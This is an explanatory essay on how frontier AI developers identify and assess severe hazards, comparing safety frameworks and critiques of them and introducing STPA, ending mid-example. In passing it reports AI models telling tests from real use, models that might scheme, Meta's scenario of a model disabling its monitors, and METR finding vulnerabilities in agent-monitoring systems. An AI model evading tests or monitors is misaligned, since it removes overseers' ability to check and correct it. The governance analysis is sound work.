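# Structured Hazard and Risk Assessment at Frontier AI Developers: Criticism, Legal Duties and Possible Standards

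## What are hazards, risks and safety frameworks?

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Since 2023 about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies describing how they will identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models. "Severe" here means harm on the scale of a biological attack, a cyberattack on essential services, or an AI system that its operators can no longer control. The companies borrow much of their vocabulary from industries that have managed dangerous equipment for decades, such as aviation, nuclear power and chemicals. Their critics use the same vocabulary, and some of the disagreement depends on distinctions between words that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech.

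### Loss, hazard and risk

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) is a manual for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of finding hazards in complex systems such as aircraft and power plants. It defines a loss as any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as deaths, environmental damage or a leak of sensitive information. It defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough.

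For example, a chemical plant might store toxic liquid in a tank two kilometres from a town. The hazard is toxic vapour escaping from the plant, and the loss is injury or death among the townspeople. If vapour escapes while the wind is blowing out to sea, it may hurt nobody, but the plant is still in a hazardous state. The engineers can do something about whether vapour escapes, but they cannot control the wind and probably cannot move the town. This difference in control is the main reason Leveson and Thomas distinguish hazards from losses.

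A corroded weld or a stuck valve is a cause of the hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to leave causes out of the first list of hazards, because listing broken parts draws attention away from accidents in which no part breaks, such as when an operator correctly follows a bad procedure.

NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2025), guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, defines a hazard more broadly, as any situation with the potential to harm people. By that definition, the full tank is already a hazard. Leveson and Thomas would not count it, because a plant needs full tanks to do its job and they define hazards as states that nobody ever wants the system to enter. The narrower definition suits AI models better. Customers pay for a capable model, much as a plant needs full tanks, and the danger comes from particular states the model can enter while people are using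 it.

Risk combines how likely a loss is with how severe it would be. Suppose the engineers expect a large escape of vapour once in 10,000 years, and the wind blows towards the town one day in five. The chance of a harmful escape is then about 1 in 50,000 a year, and the risk is that chance combined with the number of people the escape would hurt.

Suppose a developer builds a filter that blocks requests for help with breaking into hospital networks. Testers attack the filter for weeks and cannot get past it. The developer then trains the model further, which changes how it words its answers, and releases the new version behind the old filter without repeating the tests. The loss would be hospital computers failing and patients going untreated. The hazard is a model in public use that gives working attack instructions to anyone who phrases the request the right way. Skipping the tests is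 a cause of the hazard. Whether a loss follows depends on conditions outside the developer's control, such as whether a criminal group attempts an attack and how well the hospital has defended itself.

The earlier test results are of little help here. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, points out that testing safeguards in combination can expose weaknesses in parts that work correctly on their own. The risk is also harder to quantify than the tank's, because weather records can be used to estimate the wind but there are no records of future criminals' intentions. The Forum describes most risk estimates for frontier AI as qualitative and says the numbers that do exist often come from expert judgement.

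### From identifying a risk to monitoring it

ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), is a standard for any organisation and any kind of risk. It defines risk broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. ISO offers the standard as guidance and does not allow its use for certification.

An organisation that follows ISO 31000 first sets the scope of the exercise and the criteria for judging risks, including how much risk it is willing to take. It then follows five steps, which the table applies to one way the vapour could escape, through the vent of a relief valve that opens to stop the tank from bursting.

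| Step | What the organisation does | If the team listed the vent | If the team missed the vent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Finds and describes what could go wrong | The team records that the vent could release vapour | The record contains nothing about it |
| Analyse | Works out likelihood, consequences and the effect of existing controls | Engineers estimate how often the valve opens and where the vapour goes | Nobody makes an estimate |
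| Evaluate | Compares the result with the criteria | Managers find the risk above their limit | The plant's total risk looks acceptable |
| Treat | Removes the source, changes the likelihood or consequences, shares the risk, or knowingly keeps it | The plant fits equipment that cleans the vented gas | No money goes to the vent |
| Monitor | Checks that controls work and that conditions have not changed | Staff test the equipment every quarter | No instrument watches the vent |

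Engineers do overlook such vents. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists where relief devices discharge among the things that hazard reviews miss. Because the valve is there to prevent an accident, a team can easily count it as a safeguard and never ask where the vapour goes.

The last column shows how an error in the first step gets through the other four. A simple way to total a plant's risk is to multiply the probability of each listed event by its harm and add up the products. An event missing from the list adds zero to that sum, as if it were impossible, so leaving it out makes the plant look safer. Mistakes in later steps are easier to catch. If an engineer sets a likelihood ten times too low, a reviewer can see the figure and dispute it. ISO's *Risk management* (2009), the edition that the current standard replaced, acknowledged the problem in a note to its definition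 of residual risk, which says that the risk remaining after treatment "can contain unidentified risk".

Teams also delete hazards they have already found. NOPSEMA warns operators against dropping an event because an existing control makes it seem very unlikely. Controls deteriorate, and people maintain a control less carefully when they have no record of why it matters. In the hospital example, if the developer's team crosses "gives attack instructions" off its list because the filter blocks them, nobody in the later steps has a reason to test the filter again when the model changes.

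Monitoring can eventually reveal a missed hazard. ISO describes the whole process as iterative, and NOPSEMA expects operators to repeat hazard identification after a modification or an accident. But monitoring mostly tracks risks already on the list, and unlisted ones tend to emerge through incidents. The safety consultancy Risktec's *A hazard missed is a hazard uncontrolled* cites two disasters, the Longford gas explosion in Australia and the crash of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, in which investigators traced a root cause to poor hazard identification. Risktec works in this field and chose its cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. For some AI harms, even one such incident may be unacceptable because the harm could be irreversible.

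### What makes a method structured

Suppose two teams each spend a day looking for hazards at the same chemical plant. In the first team, eight experienced people brainstorm what could go wrong and list fourteen hazards. The second team divides the plant into six sections and asks the same five questions about each: what happens if the pressure is too high, the flow stops, the wrong substance arrives, an operator acts too late, or a neighbouring section fails? The team writes down all thirty answers, and where it sees no danger, it records why.

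An outsider who reads the workshop's list can judge whether the fourteen hazards are real, but not whether anyone thought about the hose that fills the tank. In the second team's record, she can look up the section that contains the hose, read the five answers and disagree with them, or find that somebody left a box empty. The second team used a structured method, a written procedure that specifies which questions analysts should ask about which parts of a system, so that others can check what they covered.

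Brainstorming and more systematic methods differ in degree, since most hazard identification involves a group of people in a room. NOPSEMA says free brainstorming can find obscure hazards that more systematic methods overlook, but it advises operators to use brainstorming to complement other techniques, never to replace them. It considers a workshop with set prompts enough to find most hazards at many facilities, and suggests more detailed techniques where a hazard is complex or a facility is of a new type.

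Much of NOPSEMA's advice concerns the written record. It advises operators to note their assumptions, the team's disagreements and gaps in knowledge, and the reason for every exclusion, partly because staff leave and memories change. Somebody else should be able to follow the resulting audit trail. ISO adds that a structured approach makes results consistent and comparable.

A structured review will still miss any hazard that none of its questions covers. According to NOPSEMA, methods that examine a plant section by section can miss dangers that arise between sections. The chemical industry has used formal reviews for decades, yet AIChE can still list what they commonly miss. But a structured review shows outsiders where the team looked, which gives them a place to start looking for what it missed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) makes a corresponding criticism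 of AI developers, whose frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and forecasting but no systematic method.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. OpenAI followed within months with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists these three as the detailed policies that companies had released before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024.

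At that summit the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. The company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately mitigated, describe how it would keep risks below them, and explain what it would do if a model crossed one. If no mitigation was enough, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies also promised to "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", but the text doesn't prescribe a method for identifying them.

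By late 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, ten from the original sixteen signatories and the others from Magic and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM, a signatory not on that list, had summarised its existing governance practices but had not published a framework for severe risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most such risk management as still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

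*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) treats a framework as having two purposes, which are to outline a company's risk management practices and to justify the claim that those practices keep risk acceptable. The second is much harder, and most of the twelve frameworks examined in the paper scored poorly against its criteria.

### How capability thresholds work

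Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which take the form "if this ability appears, then apply these safeguards". The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual sequence, in which a company first names an ability that could make a catastrophe possible. Meta gives the example of "PhD level proficiency in biology" in a scenario where somebody wants to build a biological weapon. Testers then measure whether a new model has the ability. If it does, the company adds safeguards and judges whether they reduce the danger enough for release. If they do not, the company withholds the model or restricts its use.

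Capability thresholds are attractive partly because developers can test whether a model answers hard biology questions, but nobody can reliably measure the probability that a terrorist will succeed with its help. The Forum adds that a threshold lets companies avoid building safeguards years too early and gives them a fixed point at which to act before it is too late.

A threshold measures ability, but the aim is to limit risk. Stelling and colleagues therefore want developers to connect the two through risk modelling, a step-by-step account of how a model could contribute to a loss. The account should show why a given safeguard, at a given level of ability, leaves the remaining risk below the company's stated tolerance. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the company set the threshold at the right level.

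Either half of the rule can also fail in use. The "if" depends on tests that reveal what a model can do, but Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. The "then" depends on safeguards that work on the version the public receives, and the developer in the hospital example failed to ensure this. A company can also only set thresholds for abilities that someone has identified. The Forum's members concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in harmful ways. Some also look for emerging risks outside those areas, for example by studying how people use released models.

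The design of a safety framework can change. Anthropic's original policy tied required safeguards to levels of capability, and the company rewrote it in 2026. GovAI, on balance, preferred honesty about constraints to promises that the company would not keep. The main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, periodic Risk Reports and governance. An appendix contains notes on the company's safety levels.

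### Disclosure and assurance

Disclosure means telling others what was done. A plant owner makes a disclosure when he tells the townspeople that staff inspected the relief valve in March. Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, usually gained through examination by someone independent of the person who made it. The townspeople have assurance if an independent inspector examines the valve and the maintenance log and confirms that both are in order.

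A published framework is a disclosure, and companies commit to little more than that in the Seoul text. They promise public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. They also promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks. A company could keep that second promise by stating that no outsiders take part. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their study, since a company's actual practice may be better or worse than its written commitments.

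Assurance needs an argument and someone able to test it. One form of argument is the safety case, in which a developer sets out structured reasoning, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Outside examination has begun at some developers. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the company's management, to request external reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. A month earlier METR had reported on a more direct check, in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. A truthful statement that Anthropic had such monitoring would not have shown whether it had these vulnerabilities. The exercise gives outsiders no grounds for confidence in the systems it did not cover.

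## What are frontier developers criticised for not describing?

A published framework shows outsiders only what the company chose to write down. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (September 2025), Simon Mylius drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and on surveys of such documents by METR and others. In his reading, the companies described workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but none described a systematic method of finding hazards.

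Mylius is most worried about safety cases. In a safety case, a developer splits the claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims about individual risks, then gathers evidence for each. If the team never thought of a risk, the safety case has no claim about it but still looks complete. Mylius concludes that nobody can reach high assurance without a systematic method. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a few well-chosen experts might happen to find every risk without one, although nobody else could tell that they had.

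Mylius also considers the possibility that high assurance is out of reach. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that companies probably won't produce high-assurance safety cases, because securing their systems and dealing with models that might scheme against them is too hard. Mylius answers that a better list of hazards would still improve an ordinary risk assessment. He is not neutral about whether companies need a new method, since the rest of his paper demonstrates STPA, the one he thinks they should consider.

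Other critics have added complaints of their own. A company can answer one of them and not the rest, so each needs its own test:

- No company names the method it uses to find hazards.
- No company has a process for finding risks that nobody has listed yet.
- Companies leave risks out without giving reasons.
- Companies do not estimate how likely or how severe the harms are.

### Which versions are in force?

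Most of the published criticism concerns documents that the companies have since replaced. In one part of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, compares AI companies' frameworks with the European Union's Code of Practice. The comparison covers versions published up to September 2025. The Institute found no framework from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The other five companies have all published newer frameworks since then.

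| Company | Version the Institute examined | In force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | The same, plus the Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 |
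| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 |

Anthropic changed its policy the most. Under its earlier policy, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, withdrew that promise. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The new policy commits it to a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must analyse the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it.

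Four updates followed between April and July. Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI that automates AI research twice and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once. It also narrowed the requirement to show employees a fully unredacted report, which had covered all regular-clearance staff and now covers at least 200 people. The changelog for these four updates records no change in how Anthropic looks for new threats.

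OpenAI kept its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets SB 53 and the Code of Practice. In announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026, OpenAI applied that framework to an upcoming model called Astra and concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

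### Does any company name its method?

Mylius's own criticism still applies after the rewrites, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta name no hazard-analysis technique in their current accounts of how they find risks.

OpenAI says that it uses "a variety of structured processes" to identify risks, but it doesn't say what those processes are. It lists whom it consults, including academics, independent experts, industry bodies and government agencies in the United States and Europe. The list is some help, but an outsider still can't tell what OpenAI asks them.

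Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly lists its sources as internal classifications of risk, in-house expertise and relevant outside research. The Future of Life Institute had noted that in the previous version the company credited its choice of risk areas to "early research" without describing how it chose them, and the new version keeps that phrase.

Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to describe more than the policy itself does. Each report must set out how the company identifies catastrophic risks and its criteria for choosing threat models, which are specific ways a model might cause harm. Staff experts write the assessment and colleagues check it for analytical gaps. A future Risk Report could therefore address Mylius's criticism, but another account of workshops could also satisfy the policy. Anthropic also has separate compliance frameworks for SB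 53.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the most methodical. The company starts from catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, works backwards to scenarios that could produce them, and tests for the abilities a model would need in those scenarios. For loss of control, Meta thinks many of the eventual harms are unforeseeable, so it looks at control mechanisms instead, considering how it could lose its ability to evaluate a model before release or monitor one in use. Its scenarios include a model disabling its monitors and new abilities appearing faster than the company can evaluate them.

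This is close to Leveson and Thomas's idea of a hazard as a state that people must keep a system out of. Meta says it concentrates on those two mechanisms because the routes from their failure to disaster can be identified and measured. That is a sensible reason to start with them, but it does not provide a way to find other mechanisms. Meta also says that the format of its threat-modelling exercises may vary, so a second team could not repeat one from the published description.

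The evidence on xAI is older and concerns a framework that the company has since replaced twice. The Future of Life Institute found no formal process for identifying risks in that framework, dated August 2025. xAI (2025) wrote a December version to comply with SB 53, covering malicious use and loss of control. xAI (2026) sorts model behaviours into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities, the same three groups that the Institute had found the year before. These groups help to organise risks already found, but they don't show how xAI found them, and the Institute's earlier finding can't establish that for the 2026 version.

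In the hospital example from the previous section, the filter failed after further training, although the model had learned nothing new about hacking. Google DeepMind requires a new capability assessment for a later version if the model has meaningful new abilities and the company believes these could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Meta presumes that a model keeps its risk rating after minor fine-tuning, with "at least equivalent mitigations". Neither rule would clearly catch the failing filter. OpenAI's approach might, because the company records the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk, and retraining the model ought to be one of them.

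All three companies also test their safeguards in other ways, and one of those tests could expose the problem, but only if somebody thought to run it. An analyst working through set questions would have had to ask what happens to the filter when the model changes and write down an answer.

### Does anyone look for risks that are not on the list?

Meta describes a process for finding new risks. It says it holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes or scenarios, and designs new tests if they find any. The Future of Life Institute found the same two steps in the 2025 version of Meta's process. Meta now adds that it draws on literature reviews, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. Its definition of the highest risk level includes novel dangers whose likelihood or severity it cannot bound, and Meta acknowledges in a footnote that there may always be "unknown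 unknowns". The process is thin, and Meta does not say how often it finds anything.

Google DeepMind says that it continues to assess whether severe risks could arise in other areas, but it doesn't describe a procedure for doing so. OpenAI monitors its models after release and investigates incidents, which may reveal unexpected risks, but its description of how it identifies risks includes no separate step for finding new categories of risk.

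In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to make "a compelling case" that no threat model outside its evaluations represented a substantial amount of risk. Version 3.4 of the policy does not include this promise. Anthropic now has to publish its criteria for choosing threats and give an overall risk assessment. The old promise addressed the right problem, though Anthropic had no obvious way to keep it. The new duty is easier to meet and easier for outsiders to check, but a company can explain why it chose certain threats without showing that there are no others.

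The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic and OpenAI with other activities that might reveal unknown threats, such as adversarial testing and bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for breaking its safeguards. These mostly find new routes to harms already on the company's list. For example, someone can collect a bounty for finding a new way to extract instructions for a nerve agent, but nobody has offered one for identifying a kind of harm the company hasn't considered.

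A gap in the list matters more because companies use the list to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. Under Google DeepMind's rules, a model that reaches none of the defined capability levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". The company reasons that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to the severe scenarios it has in mind. That is reasonable for those scenarios, but no level is defined for a danger outside the listed areas, so the model passes by default, as happened with the unlisted vent at the chemical plant in the previous section.

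A sensible list of risks is also weak evidence that a company searched for them. OpenAI's governance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code of Practice requires companies to include exactly those four. They may be the right four, but a company could copy them from the Code without searching for risks itself.

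### Do companies explain what they leave out?

This is the weakest of the complaints, because two of the companies now give reasons that an outsider can argue with.

Meta publishes four tests that a risk must pass before it enters the framework. First, it must be possible to identify a causal path to the outcome and define a scenario along that path that testers can simulate. Second, the outcome must be catastrophic. Third, it must be something that people cannot achieve today, at that scale or cost, without general-purpose AI. Fourth, its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta sends risks that fail any of these tests, such as harms that unfold gradually, to its other safety processes.

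The questionable requirement is that testers must be able to simulate the scenario. A risk can fail it because nobody understands the risk well enough to simulate it, and such a risk may still be dangerous. The requirement does keep Meta's framework practical, and Meta sets aside some poorly understood outcomes for further research.

OpenAI gives two reasons for doing less about nuclear threats than about biological and chemical ones. Building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and OpenAI says that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The need for fissile material and specialised equipment is a reason to think the risk is lower, but the secrecy only prevents OpenAI from measuring it.

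OpenAI has been less consistent about persuasion. Its first Preparedness Framework included a threshold for models that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests or beliefs. The company dropped the category in April 2025, saying that it did not fit its criteria for severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that society would have to supply much of the response, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. A year later, OpenAI added harmful manipulation to the governance framework as a category it calls exploratory, and which it prefers to handle by monitoring released models rather than testing them beforehand. It probably did so more because the category is on the Code's compulsory list than because of any new analysis.

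Anthropic and Google DeepMind give less detail. Anthropic leaves its criteria to its Risk Reports. Its policy's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, which the company listed in 2025 as an emerging risk under evaluation, and the policy does not explain the omission. The policy does explain that its evaluations of automated research cover only AI research, and not fields such as energy or robotics, because models are probably strongest in AI research and that field is easier to assess. Google DeepMind cites its "early research".

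### Does anyone put a number on the risk?

Several companies publish numbers for severity, but mostly to define what counts as severe. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while its Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's 2025 framework also used expected deaths and economic damage to define a catastrophic event. Companies can use such definitions to decide which risks to study, but not to estimate how many people a particular failure would hurt.

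OpenAI says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is still developing an approach for manipulation. If this is true, the complaint about probability cannot be that no company makes estimates. But OpenAI does not give the estimates alongside that statement or say how it arrives at them.

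Anthropic says on its website that its Risk Reports "quantify risk" across its deployed models, but its policy requires only an analysis of the remaining risk from each threat and an assessment of the overall risk. Anthropic could write both without giving any probabilities. Google DeepMind says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Meta asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which is a judgement about the model's role and doesn't establish how likely the scenario is.

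### What the SaferAI scores measure

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI tried to measure the gaps across the whole industry. They assessed twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, grouped under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they gave a score, the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

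Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk identification was 16%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because they worked from fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks and defined no process for identifying risks outside them.

The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, but only 47% on risk identification. Competitors' documents therefore offer examples of most of what the criteria require for governance, but less than half of what they require for risk identification.

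The scores measure documents, not conduct, so a median score of 16% does not mean that a company has found 16% of its hazards. Companies also get credit for making a commitment regardless of its quality, so a company could in principle score points for promising a poor exercise.

The researchers also adapted their criteria and weights from a risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos co-wrote the study. A low score therefore means that a document is far from SaferAI's view of good practice, which draws on aviation and nuclear power. Another group might have chosen a different ideal or weighted the criteria differently. The researchers published their reasoning for every pair, which partly makes up for this because a company that disagrees can point to the line it disputes. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

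The study also dates from 2025, before the current versions of the frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some scores would probably change if it were repeated. Meta's concern with failing controls and Anthropic's duty to publish its selection criteria seem likely to raise their scores, while Anthropic's abandoned promise about unevaluated threats might lower its score. The finding about unknown risks seems more likely to hold, because three of the four companies whose current accounts are compared above still describe no procedure for identifying such risks.

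### The argument from unreasonable confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, is more hostile. It reviews five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, published the essay in a series whose authors speak only for themselves.

The essay compares AI development to crossing a minefield. A careful walker avoids the mines she can detect, tries to get better at detecting them, and allows for those she will miss. According to the essay, most companies try to avoid the mines they can detect and some gesture at improving detection, but few allow for the mines they miss. Mature industries, it argues, assume that they have probably missed something important and plan for it.

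A company lists the risks it can foresee and decides to go ahead once it has dealt with them. The paper argues that this decision is sound only if the total risk from everything not on the list is very small, yet the company neither estimates that total nor defends the assumption that it is small. The main example is Anthropic's treatment of persuasion in 2025. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. The paper responds that a poorly understood risk needs an estimate with a wide range, and that only an argument that the risk is small would justify leaving it out.

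I find this argument persuasive as far as it goes, and it does not depend on the paper's view that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. Someone who thinks the danger is slight would still have to address the unlisted risks. The paper concedes that any number for unknown risks would be a guess, but argues that publishing the guess gives critics something to correct.

The critics have less support for their claims about the companies' motives. They take gaps in the published strategies to reflect real gaps in the plans, and say it is no coincidence that companies under commercial pressure fail to quantify their uncertainty. The companies do face that pressure, but a company might also publish little because its lawyers are cautious or its methods are immature, and the documents would look the same in each case.

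Some of the essay's details are out of date. It criticised several companies for treating test results as the limit of what a model could do, but OpenAI now says it treats a single round of testing as a lower bound. It also criticised every company for failing to assume it had missed something, and Meta now addresses this in a footnote. Neither change provides an estimate of the risk missing from the list.

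### The developers' account

By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the largest developers, says that most of these frameworks "describe structured exercises" for identifying extreme risks. Researchers begin with preliminary investigations and expert consultations, then study the most worrying areas in more depth. They may start from a disaster and ask how AI could help to cause it, or start from a model's abilities and ask what those could lead to. The Forum recommends doing both. It lists tools including forecasting studies, expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies.

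This list is nearly the same as Mylius's. He and the Forum agree on most of the facts, and much of their dispute is over whether such activities count as "structured". A tabletop exercise could meet the definition in the previous section or be a short, informal conversation, and the Forum does not say which is typical. The Forum concedes some of the critics' point about unknown risks, since it says only that "some developers" research them.

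The Forum also argues that AI developers have a harder job than the industries critics hold up as examples. A nuclear plant has one purpose, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Developers also have to prepare for abilities that no model has yet and consider people who will misuse the product deliberately. The Forum warns that considering too wide a range of hazards makes the work overly speculative. These difficulties make a complete list of hazards less attainable, but they are a weaker excuse for developers not recording where they looked. That record arguably matters more when nobody expects the list to be complete.

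Companies may also do more than they publish. Meta withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency with security, and says that its workshops on some risks have to include government officials. Engineers at Google, Google DeepMind's parent company, have published a pilot study that applied STPA, the method Mylius recommends, to the reliability of Google's own services. Keeping the details of a possible attack secret is easy to defend, but it is harder to see how naming a method would help an attacker.

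### What evidence would decide between them?

Reading more frameworks probably won't settle this. GovAI welcomed Anthropic's Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, similarly found that the update improved the framework but left it dependent on internal judgement.

The most direct evidence would be the working papers from one ordinary risk assessment exercise at one company. If they record which parts of the system the team examined, what it asked about each and why it dismissed certain dangers, then the developers are right and the criticism applies only to what they publish. Mylius is right if the papers list only who attended and which threats they identified. Companies already have these papers, so checking them would take little effort.

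Anthropic's external reviews may not cover risks that the company has failed to identify. The reviewers see a Risk Report with few or no redactions, and they can criticise its reasoning. But under its policy, Anthropic asks them whether the report contains enough information to assess "the identified risks". A reviewer could answer yes without looking for other risks, although reviewers are free to ask whether any were missed.

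Incidents offer a second kind of evidence. After one, investigators could check whether the company had already listed the hazard that caused it. One case would prove little, but if many companies had failed to list the hazards behind their own near misses, it would be hard to maintain that their unpublished methods were good. The lists would need reliable dates, because almost any incident looks foreseeable afterwards.

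A trial would be better still. Two teams of similar experience could examine the same model and its safeguards, one using the company's usual workshops and the other a structured method, and judges could compare the results without knowing which team produced which. In his demonstration, Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of an AI company's controls but made no such comparison. He can therefore say that companies have not shown their methods to be good, but not how many hazards those methods miss.

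## How does a structured hazard analysis work, step by step?

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how a system could become dangerous. Mylius thinks AI companies should consider it. An analyst lists the outcomes to prevent, draws a diagram of who gives orders to whom, asks the same four questions about every order, and then looks for reasons why somebody might give a dangerous one. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the underlying theory of accidents in the early 2000s and later developed STPA with John Thomas. Engineers have used it on aircraft, cars, railways and military systems. SAE International, which writes engineering standards, published one for STPA in March 2025.

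### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In older methods of hazard analysis, analysts mostly divide a machine into parts and ask how each could fail. Leveson was interested in accidents that this approach misses. The *STPA Handbook* gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Its software had to switch the engines off at touchdown, which it detected through sensitive sensors in the legs. Those sensors also gave a false signal whenever the legs unfolded. This was normal behaviour, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements. Although the legs, sensors and software all worked as designed, the software registered a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

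Leveson's premise is that losses come from inadequate control. A controller is any person, group or device that makes decisions to keep a process within safe limits, such as a pilot, an autopilot or an aviation regulator. Control can be lost when a part breaks, when a correct order arrives too late, or when a controller has a mistaken idea of what is going on. STPA covers broken parts, but an analyst doesn't start from them.

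Several researchers have argued that AI needs this approach. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, starting with her claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. One of its cases is a fatal 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the highway. American investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a crossing lorry, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. More reliable components would not have fixed either problem. Dobbe concludes that developers have to analyse a model together with the people who use it and the institutions around it. He also distrusts safety arguments based solely on low probabilities, because training a model to be right more often doesn't identify the situations in which its mistakes are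 dangerous.

Most of Dobbe's examples are systems with one job, such as driving a car or flagging benefit fraud, and he warns that it would be naive to expect the methods to carry over easily. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems: a tool that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They completed all four stages on each, with some adaptation. For example, an AI system's place in the diagram can change. The sepsis tool advises doctors, but it partly controls them if the hospital requires them to use it. The study is good evidence that STPA can work on AI systems, but weak evidence that it works better than other methods, because the researchers assessed STPA by reflecting on their own analyses.

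### Listing losses and drawing the diagram

The following invented example illustrates the stages. It extends the hospital case from the first section, in which a filter stops a model from helping people break into hospital networks. A release board decides whether to release the model to the public. An evaluation team tests the model and its filter, and a monitoring team watches how customers use the model.

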